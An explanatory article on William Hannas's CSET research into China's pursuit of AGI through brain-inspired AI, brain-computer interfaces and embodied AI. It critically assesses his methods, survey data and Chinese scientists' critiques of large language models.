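# William Hannas on China's pursuit of AGI and brain-inspired AI

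## Who is William Hannas, and how does he study Chinese AI?

William C. Hannas is a linguist and former Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) officer who follows Chinese science by reading what Chinese scientists, companies and officials publish. He is lead analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organisation at Georgetown University that studies how artificial intelligence and other new technologies affect security. Since 2020 he and his co-authors, chiefly the China specialist Huey-Meei Chang, have written a series of reports on China's pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds human skill at most cognitive tasks.

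Hannas holds that China is pursuing AGI by several routes at once, with state support for all of them. Chinese laboratories build large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, but they also work on AI modelled on the brain and on AI that learns by acting in the world. American companies, by contrast, have focused almost entirely on language models. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) warned in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* that Western developers may have little to fall back on if those models don't reach AGI. In *China's National Power and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an interview with Mercy Kuo for The Diplomat, Hannas said that China is not stuck in the language-model "monoculture" and "is shrewdly hedging its bets".

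### Career and books

According to CSET, Hannas began his career on submarines and as a cryptanalyst, breaking foreign ciphers. He studied Chinese and Russian history at Temple University and Chinese at the University of Chicago, and earned a doctorate in East Asian languages and linguistics at the University of Pennsylvania. Between degrees he studied and taught in Seoul and Taipei and served with the US military's Joint Special Operations Command. He later taught Chinese and Korean at Georgetown while working for the CIA's Open Source Enterprise, where he monitored Asian-language publications. He reached the CIA's Senior Intelligence Service, won its McCone Award for technological innovation three times, and became a founding member of CSET, which opened in January 2019.

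The open-source job did the most to shape his later work. Open-source intelligence, which is unrelated to open-source software, is the analysis of publicly available material. Hannas thinks it is a better way to follow foreign science than spying. He told Kuo that American agencies use what little open-source capacity they have to support secret collection, even though the most valuable foreign science is "hiding in plain sight".

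In *The Writing on the Wall*, written before his work on Chinese AI, Hannas (2003) blamed the writing systems of China, Japan and Korea for what he saw as the region's failure to make scientific breakthroughs. Eakin (2003) explained his reasoning in a New York Times article, *Writing as a Block for Asians*. A letter of the alphabet is an abstraction that corresponds to neither a syllable nor a unit of meaning, whereas a Chinese character corresponds to both. Hannas inferred that people who read characters miss out on training in the analytical, abstract thought that creative science needs. As evidence, he cited technology piracy, the number of Asians who went abroad for graduate study, and the innovative work of Asian immigrants in the West. He insisted that he was not questioning anyone's intellect.

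Victor Mair, who had taught Hannas and edited the series in which the book appeared, told Eakin that he knew of no one else with the same range of languages. Other scholars criticized the book's argument. Nathan Sivin, a historian of Chinese science, called the supposed creativity deficit "nonsense". The psychologist Steven Pinker said that Hannas would have to study every culture with a syllable-based script before he could connect script with creativity, and J. Marshall Unger, a professor of Japanese, asked how anyone could separate the effect of writing from that of other cultural features. Pinker's and Unger's objections are hard to answer with evidence from three neighbouring countries that share much besides their scripts. Hannas's later work also weakens the book's argument, because he now thinks that scientists who still write in characters might reach AGI first.

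Ten years later he wrote *Chinese Industrial Espionage* with James Mulvenon, an expert on Chinese cyber operations, and Anna Puglisi, an analyst of Chinese science policy. They described a "deliberate, state-sponsored project" to acquire foreign technology and so avoid the cost of developing it. Arturo Munoz, who reviewed the book in 2015 for the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, found the title misleading because much of the book concerns open methods: research centres that multinationals set up in China, associations of Chinese engineers in Silicon Valley, some 440,000 foreign experts working in China each year, and a vast system for indexing foreign journals and patents. His review was very favourable, as one might expect in the agency's own journal, but he thought the authors were so keen to debunk myths about Chinese spying that they played down its unusual techniques.

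Both books portray China mainly as a borrower. Hannas has moved a long way from that view at CSET. He and his colleagues concluded in 2023 that foreign contributions support Chinese AGI research but don't drive it, and he told Kuo a year later that "one should not disparage China's indigenous AI research". His warnings therefore don't reflect a lifelong habit of overrating Chinese science. His picture of the Chinese state has changed much less. In both 2013 and 2025, he describes a government that sets long-range goals and organises people to meet them, and readers should watch for places where he treats a plan as an achievement.

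### What the terms mean

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a web of simple computing units with adjustable connections. Developers train it on vast amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word, then usually train it further to follow instructions and to reason. Many LLMs now also handle images and sound.

Brain-inspired AI takes its design from the brain, and *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three senses of the term, from strictest to loosest. In the first, programmers run accurate mathematical descriptions of brain processes on a computer to reproduce the behaviour. In the second, they simulate a mental skill with ordinary algorithms and draw the parallel with the brain afterwards. In the third, any attempt to build intelligence counts as brain-inspired because intelligence first arose in brains. This last sense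 would cover nearly all of AI, including LLMs, so a count of "brain-inspired" papers means little unless the reader knows which sense it uses. Hannas also follows two related fields, connectomics (the mapping of connections among neurons and brain regions) and brain-computer interfaces (devices that read signals from the brain and sometimes write to it).

Embodied AI learns by acting in an environment. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of mobile factory robots that build a sports car, then an SUV, then a light truck, adapting to each as it comes down the line and sharing what they learn with one another. Chinese researchers also apply the term to software agents that act in simulated worlds.

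The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能 (*tōngyòng réngōng zhìnéng*), has caused more trouble than any of these. It literally means "general artificial intelligence". In Chinese, "general" applies to artificial intelligence as a whole, whereas in the English phrase it comes right before "intelligence" and suggests a person's general intelligence. Translators choose among "artificial general intelligence", "general AI" and "general-purpose AI". The choice affects what a government appears to be promising, because general-purpose AI is adaptable software and AGI is a machine as capable as a human being.

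In one document, translators at CSET chose "general purpose AI" over "AGI", reasoning that Chinese writers usually mean broadly capable AI, not AI that resembles human cognition. In 2022 Hannas and colleagues also rejected "AGI" because they thought it was too closely tied to human traits. In their January 2025 report, Hannas and colleagues still avoided the term and wrote "general artificial intelligence" (GAI), because people have long associated "AGI" with emotion, social intelligence and consciousness, which a general AI may not need. Even then, the distinction was small, since they defined GAI as AI that replicates or exceeds most human cognitive skills, which is what most people mean by AGI.

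They have since dropped it. In an interview with Kuo in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence*, Hannas and Chang explained that the AI researcher Pei Wang had proposed the Chinese term for the same concept that his colleague Ben Goertzel popularised as "AGI". Goertzel preferred Wang's word order but feared that people would misread the acronym "GAI". After reading thousands of Chinese AI documents, Hannas and Chang say that Chinese writers use the two terms interchangeably, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. The bracketed "AGI" makes the meaning clear, but when an official notice uses the Chinese phrase alone, readers still have to work out from the context how much its drafters meant to promise.

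### The reports

Chang co-wrote everything in this list, and Daniel Chou, a data scientist at CSET, worked on most of it.

- September 2020: *China AI-Brain Research*, with Catherine Aiken and Chou.
- January 2021: *China's STI Operations*, on how China monitors foreign science and technology through open sources.
- 2021: an article by Hannas and Chang on AI and brain research, in the US National Defense University's journal *PRISM*.
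- July 2022: *China's Advanced AI Research*, with Chou and Brian Fleeger.
- May 2023: a study of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), a state-backed institute, with Chang as first author.
- 2023: *China's Cognitive AI Research*, with Chou and Maximilian Riesenhuber, a Georgetown neuroscientist.
- March 2024: a survey of Chinese research on brain-computer interfaces for non-medical purposes.
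- January 2025: *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, with Riesenhuber and Chou.
- May 2025: *Wuhan's AI Development*, with Chou.
- December 2025: *China's Embodied AI*, with Chou and Valentin Weber of the German Council on Foreign Relations. This is the newest report that CSET lists.

### How he works

*China's Cognitive AI Research*, which CSET published in 2023, gives the fullest account of the procedure. Hannas, Chang, Riesenhuber and Chou followed eight steps to find out whether Chinese scientists who claimed to be working toward AGI were publishing research that matched that claim.

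1. *Choose search terms.* The team drew up a dozen categories of ability and technology that a more general AI might need, among them memory, common-sense reasoning, embodiment and brain-like hardware. They wrote search terms for each in Chinese and English and checked that the translations were authentic.
2. *Search.* They ran the terms through scholarly databases, including the Chinese aggregator CNKI, and through the open internet. This produced about 500 documents, nearly all from 2018 to 2022, the years after China's national AI plan of 2017.
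3. *Select.* They threw out neuroscience with no real AI in it, then scored what remained. A subject expert's approval earned a paper two points. A well-ranked journal, national funding, frequent citation and frequent downloading earned one point each. Papers with three points or more, about a third of the total, counted as "interesting".
4. *Search again.* They looked up the authors of the interesting papers to find work that the first search had missed, and followed other leads such as funding codes and CNKI's lists of related papers. A second search of this kind can double the number of documents.
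5. *Merge the results and identify people and institutions.*
6. *Have experts assess the nature and quality of the work.*
7. *Work out who the main researchers and institutions are.*
8. *Judge the state of the field and where it is heading.*

The fifth step gave the team some of its worst trouble. A Chinese name written in characters usually identifies a person well. In an English-language journal, however, the name of BIGAI's director, Zhu Songchun, may be shortened to "Zhu, S.", and a romanised syllable can correspond to dozens of different characters. Although Hannas had written a book about Asian scripts, *Asia's Orthographic Dilemma* (1997), he and his co-authors failed to match 30 percent of first authors on English-language papers to names in characters.

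They ended up with 850 papers, from which they identified about 1,760 Chinese authors and 370 Chinese institutions. They concluded that China's claim to be working toward AGI was genuine.

A collection like this is good evidence of who works on what, and where. It can also show whether organisations do the work they talk about. In 2022 the team had named 20 organisations that professed an interest in AGI, and 17 of them turned up among the 850 papers, with an average of 25.2 papers each against 3.9 for Chinese institutions generally. This supports the team's earlier list, but some of the result comes from the way the team searched. Its leads included the names of top scientists from its own earlier research and the studies that Chinese AI institutes featured on their websites. A search that starts partly from known scientists tends to find the places where they work.

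The team also used broad criteria, including both work that copies the brain and ordinary machine learning aimed at human-like skills. They justified this in an endnote with Deng Xiaoping's remark that a cat's colour does not matter if it catches mice. Broad criteria are reasonable if the question is whether Chinese scientists are working on the ingredients of AGI. But they make the 850 papers much weaker evidence that China has taken a different approach from the United States, because American researchers also publish on memory, planning and robot navigation, and the team ran no matching search on American work. We also can't tell from the 850 papers how large a part of Chinese AI such research makes up. The team discarded thousands of papers on self-driving cars, surveillance and other routine applications, and wrote that their collection was never meant to represent Chinese AI as a whole.

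Hannas and his co-authors acknowledge other gaps. Governments keep strategic research out of the journals. The team could not read Chinese theses and dissertations in full, though their titles suggested that a higher proportion might be relevant than in the journals. Outsiders can inspect the 850 papers but cannot reproduce the expert judgements used to select them. For the January 2025 report, Hannas and colleagues used a much lighter version of the method: they gathered statements by prominent scientists, reviewed 63 papers and picked out 24 that deal with the failings of LLMs. This is enough to show that some prominent scientists have doubts about LLMs, but not to estimate how many Chinese scientists share them.

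Capability is the hardest thing to judge from publications. A paper on a robot that learns in simulation shows that somebody is working on the problem, but it is much weaker evidence that the robot can cope with a real kitchen. Hannas and colleagues acknowledge in the December 2025 report that it remains difficult to establish how well Chinese laboratories transfer skills from simulation to the physical world, or how much of this research will hasten AGI and how much will just produce better robots. They say that a few analysts who can read Chinese, helped by the occasional goodwill visit, get only "a fractional view of China's AI progress", which is why Hannas wants the US government to take over the monitoring and greatly expand it.

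## What routes to AGI has he found in China besides language models?

Hannas began with neuroscience. *China AI-Brain Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2020) described a nationwide Chinese effort, under way since 2016, to "merge" artificial and human intelligence, both by making AI work more like a brain and by building devices that connect brains to computers. Chinese scientists divide the work into brain-inspired AI, connectomics and brain-computer interfaces (BCIs). In *China’s “New Generation” AI-Brain Project*, Hannas and Chang counted 27 uses of the word "brain" in the national AI plan of 2017 and complained that Western discussion of the plan had missed this part of it entirely.

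### Copying the brain

Hannas and colleagues concentrated on the strictest of the three senses of "brain-inspired", in which programmers copy how neurons work. They call this "strong" brain-inspired AI, as opposed to the "weak" kind, which only imitates a mental skill. The strong kind is attractive for its efficiency. A human brain runs on about 25 watts, while ordinary neural networks need a lot of power and many examples, and tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones.

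Spiking neural networks are one attempt to do better. A unit in an ordinary network adds up its inputs and passes on a number at every step. A spiking unit stores its inputs and stays silent until the total reaches a threshold, when it sends out a pulse and starts again. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation (CASIA), a state institute that works on both large models and brain-inspired AI, give the rule for the usual simple version. In the notation of Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SpikingBrain*, slightly simplified, it is:

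v(next) = λ·v − θ·s + x

Here v is the charge stored in the unit, x is the new input, θ is the threshold, and λ is a number below 1 that makes the charge leak away. The spike s is 1 if v has reached θ, and 0 otherwise. Suppose λ = 0.9, θ = 1 and the input is a steady 0.4. The charge climbs from 0.4 to 0.76 to 1.08, the unit fires, and the charge drops to 0.38 and climbs again, so the unit fires every third step. A stronger input makes it fire more often. The timing of the spikes carries information, and on a suitable chip a silent unit uses very little energy.

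Connectomics provides the wiring diagrams for such models. By 2020, when Hannas and colleagues wrote, scientists had mapped all 302 neurons of a roundworm and some 25,000 in a fly, while a human brain has about 86 billion. The Chinese Academy of Sciences had budgeted 600 million yuan (about $84 million) over ten years to chart how groups of neurons in different brain regions work together. Christof Koch, an American neuroscientist who read a draft of the report, told Hannas and his colleagues that the project had so far "netted only modest new scientific insights".

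Brain-computer interfaces are part of the programme because they might one day link people directly to a computer's memory and processing power, which would extend human intelligence instead of building a separate artificial one.

Hannas and colleagues found 30 Chinese institutions that worked mainly in one or more of these fields. Their average opening year was 2013, compared with 2017 for AI colleges and institutes in general. The researchers took this as a sign that China took up brain research before its government turned to AI. The comparison is even weaker than the researchers acknowledged, because the figures for AI colleges cover only 2015 to 2019, and a steady stream of new colleges over those years would average 2017 no matter what had happened earlier. The 2006 national science plan is much better evidence because, as Hannas and Chang point out, it already listed brain science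 and cognition among the top research priorities.

Jennifer Wang, a computational neuroscientist who assessed the research for the 2020 report, found that some provincial institutions had been content to take the extra money in 2016 and continue their existing work. But she also found a core of scientists, concentrated in Beijing and Shanghai, who did want to derive general principles of computing from brain data. Hannas and his co-authors saw no sign of an imminent breakthrough to AGI. They expected researchers to reproduce the brain's features slowly, piece by piece.

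### What 49 scientists said

For the same report, the team sent a 42-question online survey to nearly 850 Chinese researchers between January and March 2020. Of these, 390 specialised in brain-inspired AI, and the others worked more generally on AI or neuroscience. The team received 49 complete replies, a response rate of 5.8 percent. The survey period overlapped with the Chinese New Year holiday and the outbreak of COVID-19.

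Of those who replied, 74 percent expected brain-inspired AI to lead to AGI some day. Among those who predicted AGI, 63 percent put it more than ten years away. Of all respondents, 96 percent wanted international structures and agreements to keep advanced AI safe.

About 36 of the 49 respondents expected brain-inspired AI to lead to AGI. Even with a random sample of that size, the true figure could easily be 12 percentage points higher or lower. This sample was far from random, because about 94 percent of the people approached did not complete the survey, and half of those who did were specialists in brain-inspired AI, with good reason to believe in their own field. The specialists were more confident than the generalists, at 83 percent (20 of 24) against 64 percent (16 of 25), but chance could easily produce that gap. The near-unanimity on safety agreements is less likely to be a result of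 chance, although scientists who answer an American research centre's questionnaire may also be unusually keen on international cooperation.

Hannas and Chang later presented the 74 and 83 percent figures as findings about China's AI scientists and its brain-inspired AI specialists. The survey can't support that, but it does show that some Chinese researchers hope to reach AGI through brain-based approaches.

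### Widening the search, 2022 to 2024

In their 2022 report on advanced AI, Hannas and colleagues added mainstream machine learning, including language models, to their coverage of brain-inspired AI and BCIs, and profiled some 30 organisations. They called large-scale machine learning "the main focus of resources and attention" in China as well as globally. Hannas later warned about American reliance on language models, but he has never claimed that China neglects them.

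One of the report's case studies is Xiamen University, which had an "artificial brain" project under the AGI researcher Hugo de Garis until 2011. Ten years later, Hannas and colleagues found a new AI institute there, along with joint papers between the university and companies that had AGI programmes, including 93 with Tencent and 46 with Huawei. They acknowledged that they had not found a "hot" AGI programme, but concluded that the university was moving back toward AGI, "if it ever left it". That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because joint papers with Tencent can be about almost anything.

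The authors made the opposite mistake in Wuhan, where they noticed two large brain-mapping grants but treated them as outliers and moved on. China's main science foundation had awarded the grants, worth $13 million together, when its average grant for AI-brain research was about $115,000. The authors also missed the opening of a large AI computing centre in the city in May 2021.

For its 2023 report on cognitive AI, the CSET team collected 850 papers, of which 153 came from Peking University, 152 from CASIA, 139 from Tsinghua University and 104 from the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. With another 39 from BIGAI, the team credited five Beijing institutions with 587 papers, or 70 percent of the collection. That share is probably too high, because 587 is the sum of the five counts. Some researchers hold posts at both CASIA and the academy's university, so a paper that lists both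 would count twice. Beijing still has a large lead. Only 66 papers listed an American affiliation, which fits the team's view that foreign help plays only a supporting part. The team also cautioned that modelling human cognition might not be the fastest or most likely path to AGI.

In *Bibliometric Analysis of China’s Non-Therapeutic Brain-Computer Interface Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2024) looked for BCI research that could enhance healthy people as well as treat patients. They started with 1,562 papers, had two experts select the relevant ones, and followed co-authors and references to find more. The final set had 663 papers and 114 patents. Tianjin University led with 95 papers, and about 84 percent of the papers had no foreign co-author.

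Most of the researchers used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. It is cheap and safe, but the signal is poor. Wang, one of the two experts, compared it to listening to a concert through walls. Conventional EEG interfaces extract a few bits of information per minute, perhaps tens, and machine learning has raised that at least tenfold. This is enough to detect tiredness or mood, and surprisingly many of the Chinese papers deal with emotion. The other expert, the neuroscientist Maximilian Riesenhuber, called steering drones by EEG a gimmick for now, since people do it far better by hand. Implanted electrodes carry much more information but require surgery.

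Hannas and colleagues rated China's non-invasive brain-computer interface research as comparable with that of other advanced countries and its invasive research as approaching global standards. He was less guarded when WIRED asked him about a Chinese company's demonstration of a monkey moving a robotic arm by thought. He called the country's work at least as advanced as anyone else's, according to CSET's *China Has a Controversial Plan for Brain-Computer Interfaces*.

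Of all the routes he follows, brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) have the weakest connection with AGI. While preparing the 2023 report, the team found 4,078 Chinese papers on BCIs, only a few of which focused specifically on AGI. The 2024 authors suggest that joining human and machine intelligence could eventually "snowball" into a form of general intelligence. This is long-term speculation, and progress in detecting moods does little to support it.

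### Wuhan: AI for factories and a simulated society

By 2025 Hannas had shifted his attention to embodied AI and back to Wuhan, which he had overlooked. In the May 2025 report, he and his colleagues describe the city as the test bed for an approach to AGI in which AI learns from its surroundings while serving the people and businesses there. Two groups run separate projects in Wuhan.

CASIA, Huawei and a local development zone announced their project in May 2021. It centres on Zidong Taichu, an AI model that handles text, images and sound. Its developers say it has 100 billion parameters (adjustable connections). The computing centre that hosts the model had reportedly served 300 companies by September 2024 and helped them develop more than 200 applications. Its users include a project to interpret satellite images. The developers want the model to "evolve" through use in open and complex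 environments, which Hannas and colleagues contrast with Western models that learn from static data.

The contrast is weaker than they suggest, because Zidong Taichu is itself a large generative model. Hannas and colleagues had reported in 2022 that one of its leading developers, Wang Jinqiao, credited OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in 2021 with opening the way from specialised to general AI. CASIA's work in Wuhan is poor evidence of a different route to AGI, though it does show a state institute bringing a large model into industry quickly.

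The second project is more unusual. In November 2022 Peking University set up an institute in Wuhan to build a "large-scale social simulator", with BIGAI's director, Zhu Songchun, as chief scientist. From the developers' statements, it should work roughly like this:

1. Engineers gather data on individuals, groups and public services.
2. They build a three-dimensional virtual society with millions of inhabitants, and model the values that motivate each of them. (Zhu believes that a general AI must have values to drive it.)
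3. They run the simulation forward to see how people might respond to different decisions.
4. Officials use the results for planning and for "early warning" of social problems.

Zhu presented version 1.0 of the simulator in October 2024 and named the monitoring of population flows as one use. Hannas and colleagues expect that the simulator will also help the authorities manage people's behaviour, and that it will become more intelligent by learning from that behaviour, with the Communist Party's values built in. They think Beijing intends to extend the system to the whole country.

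The surveillance worry is reasonable, given what Zhu and his colleagues say the simulator is for. The claim about AGI is much less well supported. It rests on speeches, news releases and funding guidelines, and the authors cite no test of how well the simulator predicts what real people do, or of whether using it has made any AI more capable. A virtual city of simulated people is also very different from a robot that learns what happens when it drops a cup. Chinese researchers call both embodied, but success with one would tell us little about the other.

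### Robots as national policy

In the December 2025 report, Hannas and colleagues trace the rise of embodied AI in official policy:

- May 2023: Beijing's city government listed embodied and brain-like intelligence among the "new paths" to explore in general AI.
- November 2023: The industry ministry urged developers to build a "brain" for humanoid robots, based on large AI models.
- October 2024: China's National Library of Standards issued a scale for grading embodied intelligence. The top grade, G5, is AGI.
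- February 2025: Beijing set out to deploy some 10,000 embodied robots and create an industrial cluster worth 100 billion yuan (about $13.8 billion) by 2027.
- March 2025: Premier Li Qiang included embodied intelligence in the government's annual work report for the first time.
- October 2025: The Communist Party's Central Committee picked it for accelerated development, along with BCIs and a handful of other technologies.

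The authors also counted Chinese papers on embodied AI from January 2022 to September 2025. Tsinghua came first with 43, followed by Peking University with 26 and Zhejiang University with 17. These counts are small for almost four years, so they are more useful for ranking institutions than for judging the size of the field. China Unicom, a state-owned telephone operator, was the only company among the top 25 contributors, with 11 papers.

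The policy record clearly shows that embodied AI has become a national priority, but it is much less clear that AGI is the reason. A government that only wanted to sell robots and automate its factories would have taken nearly all the same steps. Beijing's February 2025 plan is mostly about sensors, motion control, chips, shared data and test sites, and its firm targets are for robots and revenue. AGI appears at the top of a grading scale and in scientists' statements, neither of which commits anyone to building it.

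Hannas and colleagues reply that Chinese planners see no conflict between the two aims, since robots can be useful now and also gather the experience that a general AI would need. Many of the scientists do say this, but we can't infer from it how long the government would keep paying for AGI research if the robots sold well and AGI failed to appear. Hannas and colleagues concede that embodiment will not lead automatically to AGI.

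Embodied AI in China still uses language models. The industry ministry wants large models to serve as robot brains. Hannas and colleagues give the example of the Xialan S02, a humanoid robot meant for malls and convention centres, which recognises faces and lets users choose which company's language model will run it.

### Results so far

Some early Chinese forecasts can now be checked. Hannas and colleagues reported that in 2016 Han Xue and other Shanghai researchers anticipated "major breakthroughs" in brain-like computers and brain-inspired AI by 2025. CASIA's SpikingBrain models, which appeared in September 2025, are a good test of that forecast because they come from one of the institutes Hannas has followed most closely.

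Pan and colleagues did not build them from scratch. They took Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary Chinese language model, and changed two things. The first was attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each word to earlier ones. Standard attention compares every word with all the words before it, so a text twice as long takes about four times as much work. In half of the smaller model's layers, the team replaced this with a running summary of fixed size, S, which the model updates at each word:

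S(new) = S(old) + k·v

Here k and v are lists of numbers that the model computes from the latest word. It adds their product, a table of numbers, to the summary. The other layers use only a fixed window of recent text. The amount of computation now grows in proportion to the length of the text.

The team also replaced the continuous values inside the network with whole-number spike counts. About 69 percent of the resulting signals are zeros, which a suitable chip could skip to save energy.

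The two SpikingBrain models performed about as well as comparable open models after further training on about 150 billion tokens (words or parts of words), roughly 2 percent of what developers normally use. The smaller one started to answer a four-million-token input more than 100 times faster. The larger has 76 billion parameters. The team trained both on hundreds of chips from the Chinese company MetaX, which matters because China wants to do without Nvidia. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published *SpikingBrain* in 2026.

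This is a useful gain in efficiency, but it comes mainly from the changes to attention, and brain-inspired design contributed only modestly. To make the spikes practical in a large model, Pan and colleagues dropped the leak (λ in the rule above) and calculated each unit's spike count in a single step. On ordinary chips the "spikes" are therefore just whole numbers, and they become timed pulses only on specialised hardware. By Hannas's classification, SpikingBrain is some way from "strong" brain-inspired AI. It still produces text by predicting the next token, and it falls well short of a new path to general intelligence. Other forecasts have later deadlines. In 2019, Huang Tiejun of Peking University and two co-authors predicted that spiking networks would produce machines that far outperform the brain within 20 years.

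BCIs have produced more results, though in medicine. By June 2026 China's medical regulator had approved five BCI-related products, and the national registry listed at least 134 clinical trials. None of this shows whether BCIs can make healthy people more intelligent.

The results in embodied AI are mostly machines and the tools to train them. Shanghai's state-backed robotics centre has a simulation platform that can train 100 kinds of robot with a single codebase, and a centre in Ningbo has built a humanoid that its makers say is precise to a tenth of a millimetre. Hannas and colleagues rightly present these as signs of momentum, but a precise robot can't necessarily cope with an unfamiliar task. The Chinese system that did most to change Western views of the country's progress toward AGI in 2025 was a language model from DeepSeek, and Hannas and colleagues open their report on Wuhan with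 it.

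## Why do leading Chinese scientists doubt language models, and do their objections hold?

In January 2025, the month DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, Hannas and colleagues published *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*. They quoted ten senior Chinese scientists and found widespread doubt that LLMs could lead to AGI "by themselves". Most of the ten want to add something to LLMs, and only a few want to do without them. Elsewhere, Hannas and his colleagues drop "by themselves" and write of the "non-viability of LLMs" as a path to AGI, a much stronger claim than most of the scientists make.

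### Who rejects LLMs, and who would add to them

The firmest critic is Zhu Songchun, who founded BIGAI on the premise that LLMs are a dead end. He compares China's work on them to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. Zeng Yi, who runs a brain-inspired AI laboratory at CASIA, is building an AGI platform out of spiking neural networks. He believes that AI can become truly beneficial "only by mirroring the structure of the human brain" and the way it evolved. But he made that statement in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, so it can't be a judgement on the systems that came afterwards.

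Four of the others would keep LLMs and supplement them:

- Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor, founded Zhipu, one of China's main LLM companies. He expects scaling (making models better with more data, parameters and computing power) to go on working for a long time. But he also thinks that human-level AI must be "embodied in the world", and that studying the brain may inspire it.
- Huang Tiejun founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute that builds large models. He named three paths to AGI (models trained on big data, embodied models that learn by trial and error, and brain emulation) and wanted to combine them.
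- Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the internet company Baidu, wants to join generative models to the laws of physics and to knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts and the relations between them.
- Xu Bo, the director of CASIA, wrote with the neuroscientist Pu Muming that interaction with an environment would help LLMs grow toward AGI. CASIA's SpikingBrain, which adds brain-inspired features to an existing language model, fits this approach well.

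Hannas and his co-authors took all these statements from sources published by July 2024. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering.

### The objections

The scientists' most basic complaint is that LLMs have no grounding in the world. A text-only model learns what a cup is from the words that tend to appear near "cup", without ever handling one. Zhang thinks such models can't "truly understand the physical world", and Huang wanted AI to process several senses in real time. Hannas and colleagues doubt that pictures, video and sound would help much, because they think these change a model's inputs and outputs but add little to its intelligence.

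Zhu also complains that language models are weak at causal reasoning. They learn from text which things go together, so a model may predict wet streets from umbrellas without representing rain as the cause of both. In a 2023 paper, Tang Xiaojuan, Zhu and colleagues concluded that LLMs rely on the familiar meanings of words more than on the rules of logic. Hannas and his co-authors cite this as evidence that the models' vast memory for text had concealed their deficiencies in reasoning.

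Hallucination, the confident statement of falsehoods, has a related cause. A neural network fills gaps by blending what it has learned. According to Hannas and colleagues, it doesn't keep these blends separate from stored facts, whereas the brain does. It therefore produces false sentences in the same way as true ones. Zheng Qinghua, the president of Tongji University, complained that LLMs can't detect their own errors or identify the causes.

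Zheng also mentioned forgetting. The same connections store everything a network has learned, so training it on something new can overwrite something old. A trained model can use new information that fits in its context window, the amount of text it can process at once, but it can't easily learn anything beyond that without retraining.

The last objection is that LLMs need too much data and energy. They learn from trillions of words or parts of words, far more than any child hears. Xu and Pu attribute some of this demand to backpropagation, the usual training method, which works backwards from each error to adjust the connections throughout the network. They suggest improving backpropagation, or even replacing it, with rules closer to how living neurons change.

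Experts outside China make similar criticisms. Hannas and colleagues acknowledge this, and they begin their report with such critics, including Gary Marcus and François Chollet. The quotations show that Chinese scientists know about the same problems as everyone else, but they don't show whether China is doing more about them.

### Zhu's alternative

Zhu describes LLMs as "big data, small task" because developers train them on enormous amounts of text to do one simple thing, predict the next token. In *Song-Chun Zhu*, an interview that CSET translated, he told Yuan (2025) that he wants the reverse. In his "small data, big tasks" approach, an agent learns from few examples while it tries to do many different things.

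Zhu requires a general AI to handle an unlimited range of tasks, find tasks for itself, and act on values instead of reacting passively to data. It needs values to find its own tasks. For example, a household robot that values a clean floor has a reason to act when it notices spilled milk, and can plan the cleaning without waiting for an order. *Zhu Songchun: Don't Let "Musk Faith" Lead China's AI Industry Astray* (Xiao Jing, 2026) describes the three parts of Zhu's framework for such an agent: a cognitive architecture (C) that organises information and decisions, a set of abilities (U) such as perception and movement, and a value system (V) that chooses goals.

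BIGAI's prototype is Tongtong, a simulated child. In Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, Zhu says Tongtong started in a small room with a table of toys, learned to pick them up and stack them, and then moved into a three-bedroom apartment with simulated parents and grandparents. Her world later expanded to include a younger brother, a kindergarten and a town. BIGAI's researchers put some of her abilities at the level of a five- or six-year-old.

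Zhu's team uses its own scale for this, the Tong Test, which draws on developmental tests for infants and measures values as well as abilities. Such a test is useful to the people building the agent, but we can't use it to compare Tongtong with an LLM. She also doesn't fully escape the grounding problem. Programmers decided how the toys in her room would fall, so she learns their version of physics.

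Hannas and colleagues see three purposes in Zhu's emphasis on values. The first is to give an AI a motive to explore and learn, which Zhu thinks LLMs lack. The second is to make it safe, because an AI that shares its users' values would need fewer of the patches developers now apply to bad answers. The third is to keep it in line with Communist Party ideology, "potentially forever".

The first two purposes come from Zhu's own statements. For the third, the authors quote him on "the national economy and people's livelihood" and on shared values as the basis of trust, but he doesn't mention the Party in any of the passages they quote. Their inference is plausible for a state-backed institute in Beijing, but it doesn't explain why the government would prefer Zhu's approach over LLMs. Chinese regulators have had rules for generative AI since 2023, and more than 90 companies in a single Beijing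 district were developing large models in 2024.

The safety argument also has a weakness that the authors don't discuss. If its values are badly chosen, an agent that sets its own tasks may act on them, rather than just give bad answers as a chatbot would. Building values into such an agent makes it more important to get them right, and Zhu still has to explain how anyone would check that they are.

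### The 24 papers

To see whether Chinese scientists were acting on their doubts, Hannas and colleagues searched for papers published since 2021, with mainly Chinese authors, that mentioned both AGI and LLMs. A search of CSET's collection of scholarly databases found 35 papers, and a web search found 43 more. The lead analyst rejected 15 of the 78 as off topic, and a subject expert chose the 24 from the remaining 63. Hannas and colleagues don't say what the other 39 papers concluded.

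The 24 papers are a mixed collection. Two come from Zeng's work on spiking networks, and another, by Zhang Tielin and Xu Bo, offers a brain-inspired remedy for forgetting. These papers support the authors' case. But at least four others describe ways to improve language models, such as adapting them to specialised subjects or fine-tuning them more efficiently, which doesn't suggest that the researchers have given up on the technology. Cheng Bing's paper celebrates the "huge new paradigm space" that ChatGPT has opened for economists. The oldest paper, from 2021, proposes a way to control what a language model writes. Its authors include Tang and Yang Zhilin, who went on to found Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi language models.

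Zhu's name is on six of the papers, and his institute appears on ten. Hannas and his co-authors think that bylines like these add "authenticity" to what the scientists say in public. The bylines show that Zhu and Zeng pursue the kind of research they advocate, but they don't add independent support for their views, since the quotations and the papers mostly come from the same few laboratories.

As with the 850 papers from 2023, the authors didn't run a matching search for American work, so the 24 don't show that China is more inclined than the United States to look beyond language models.

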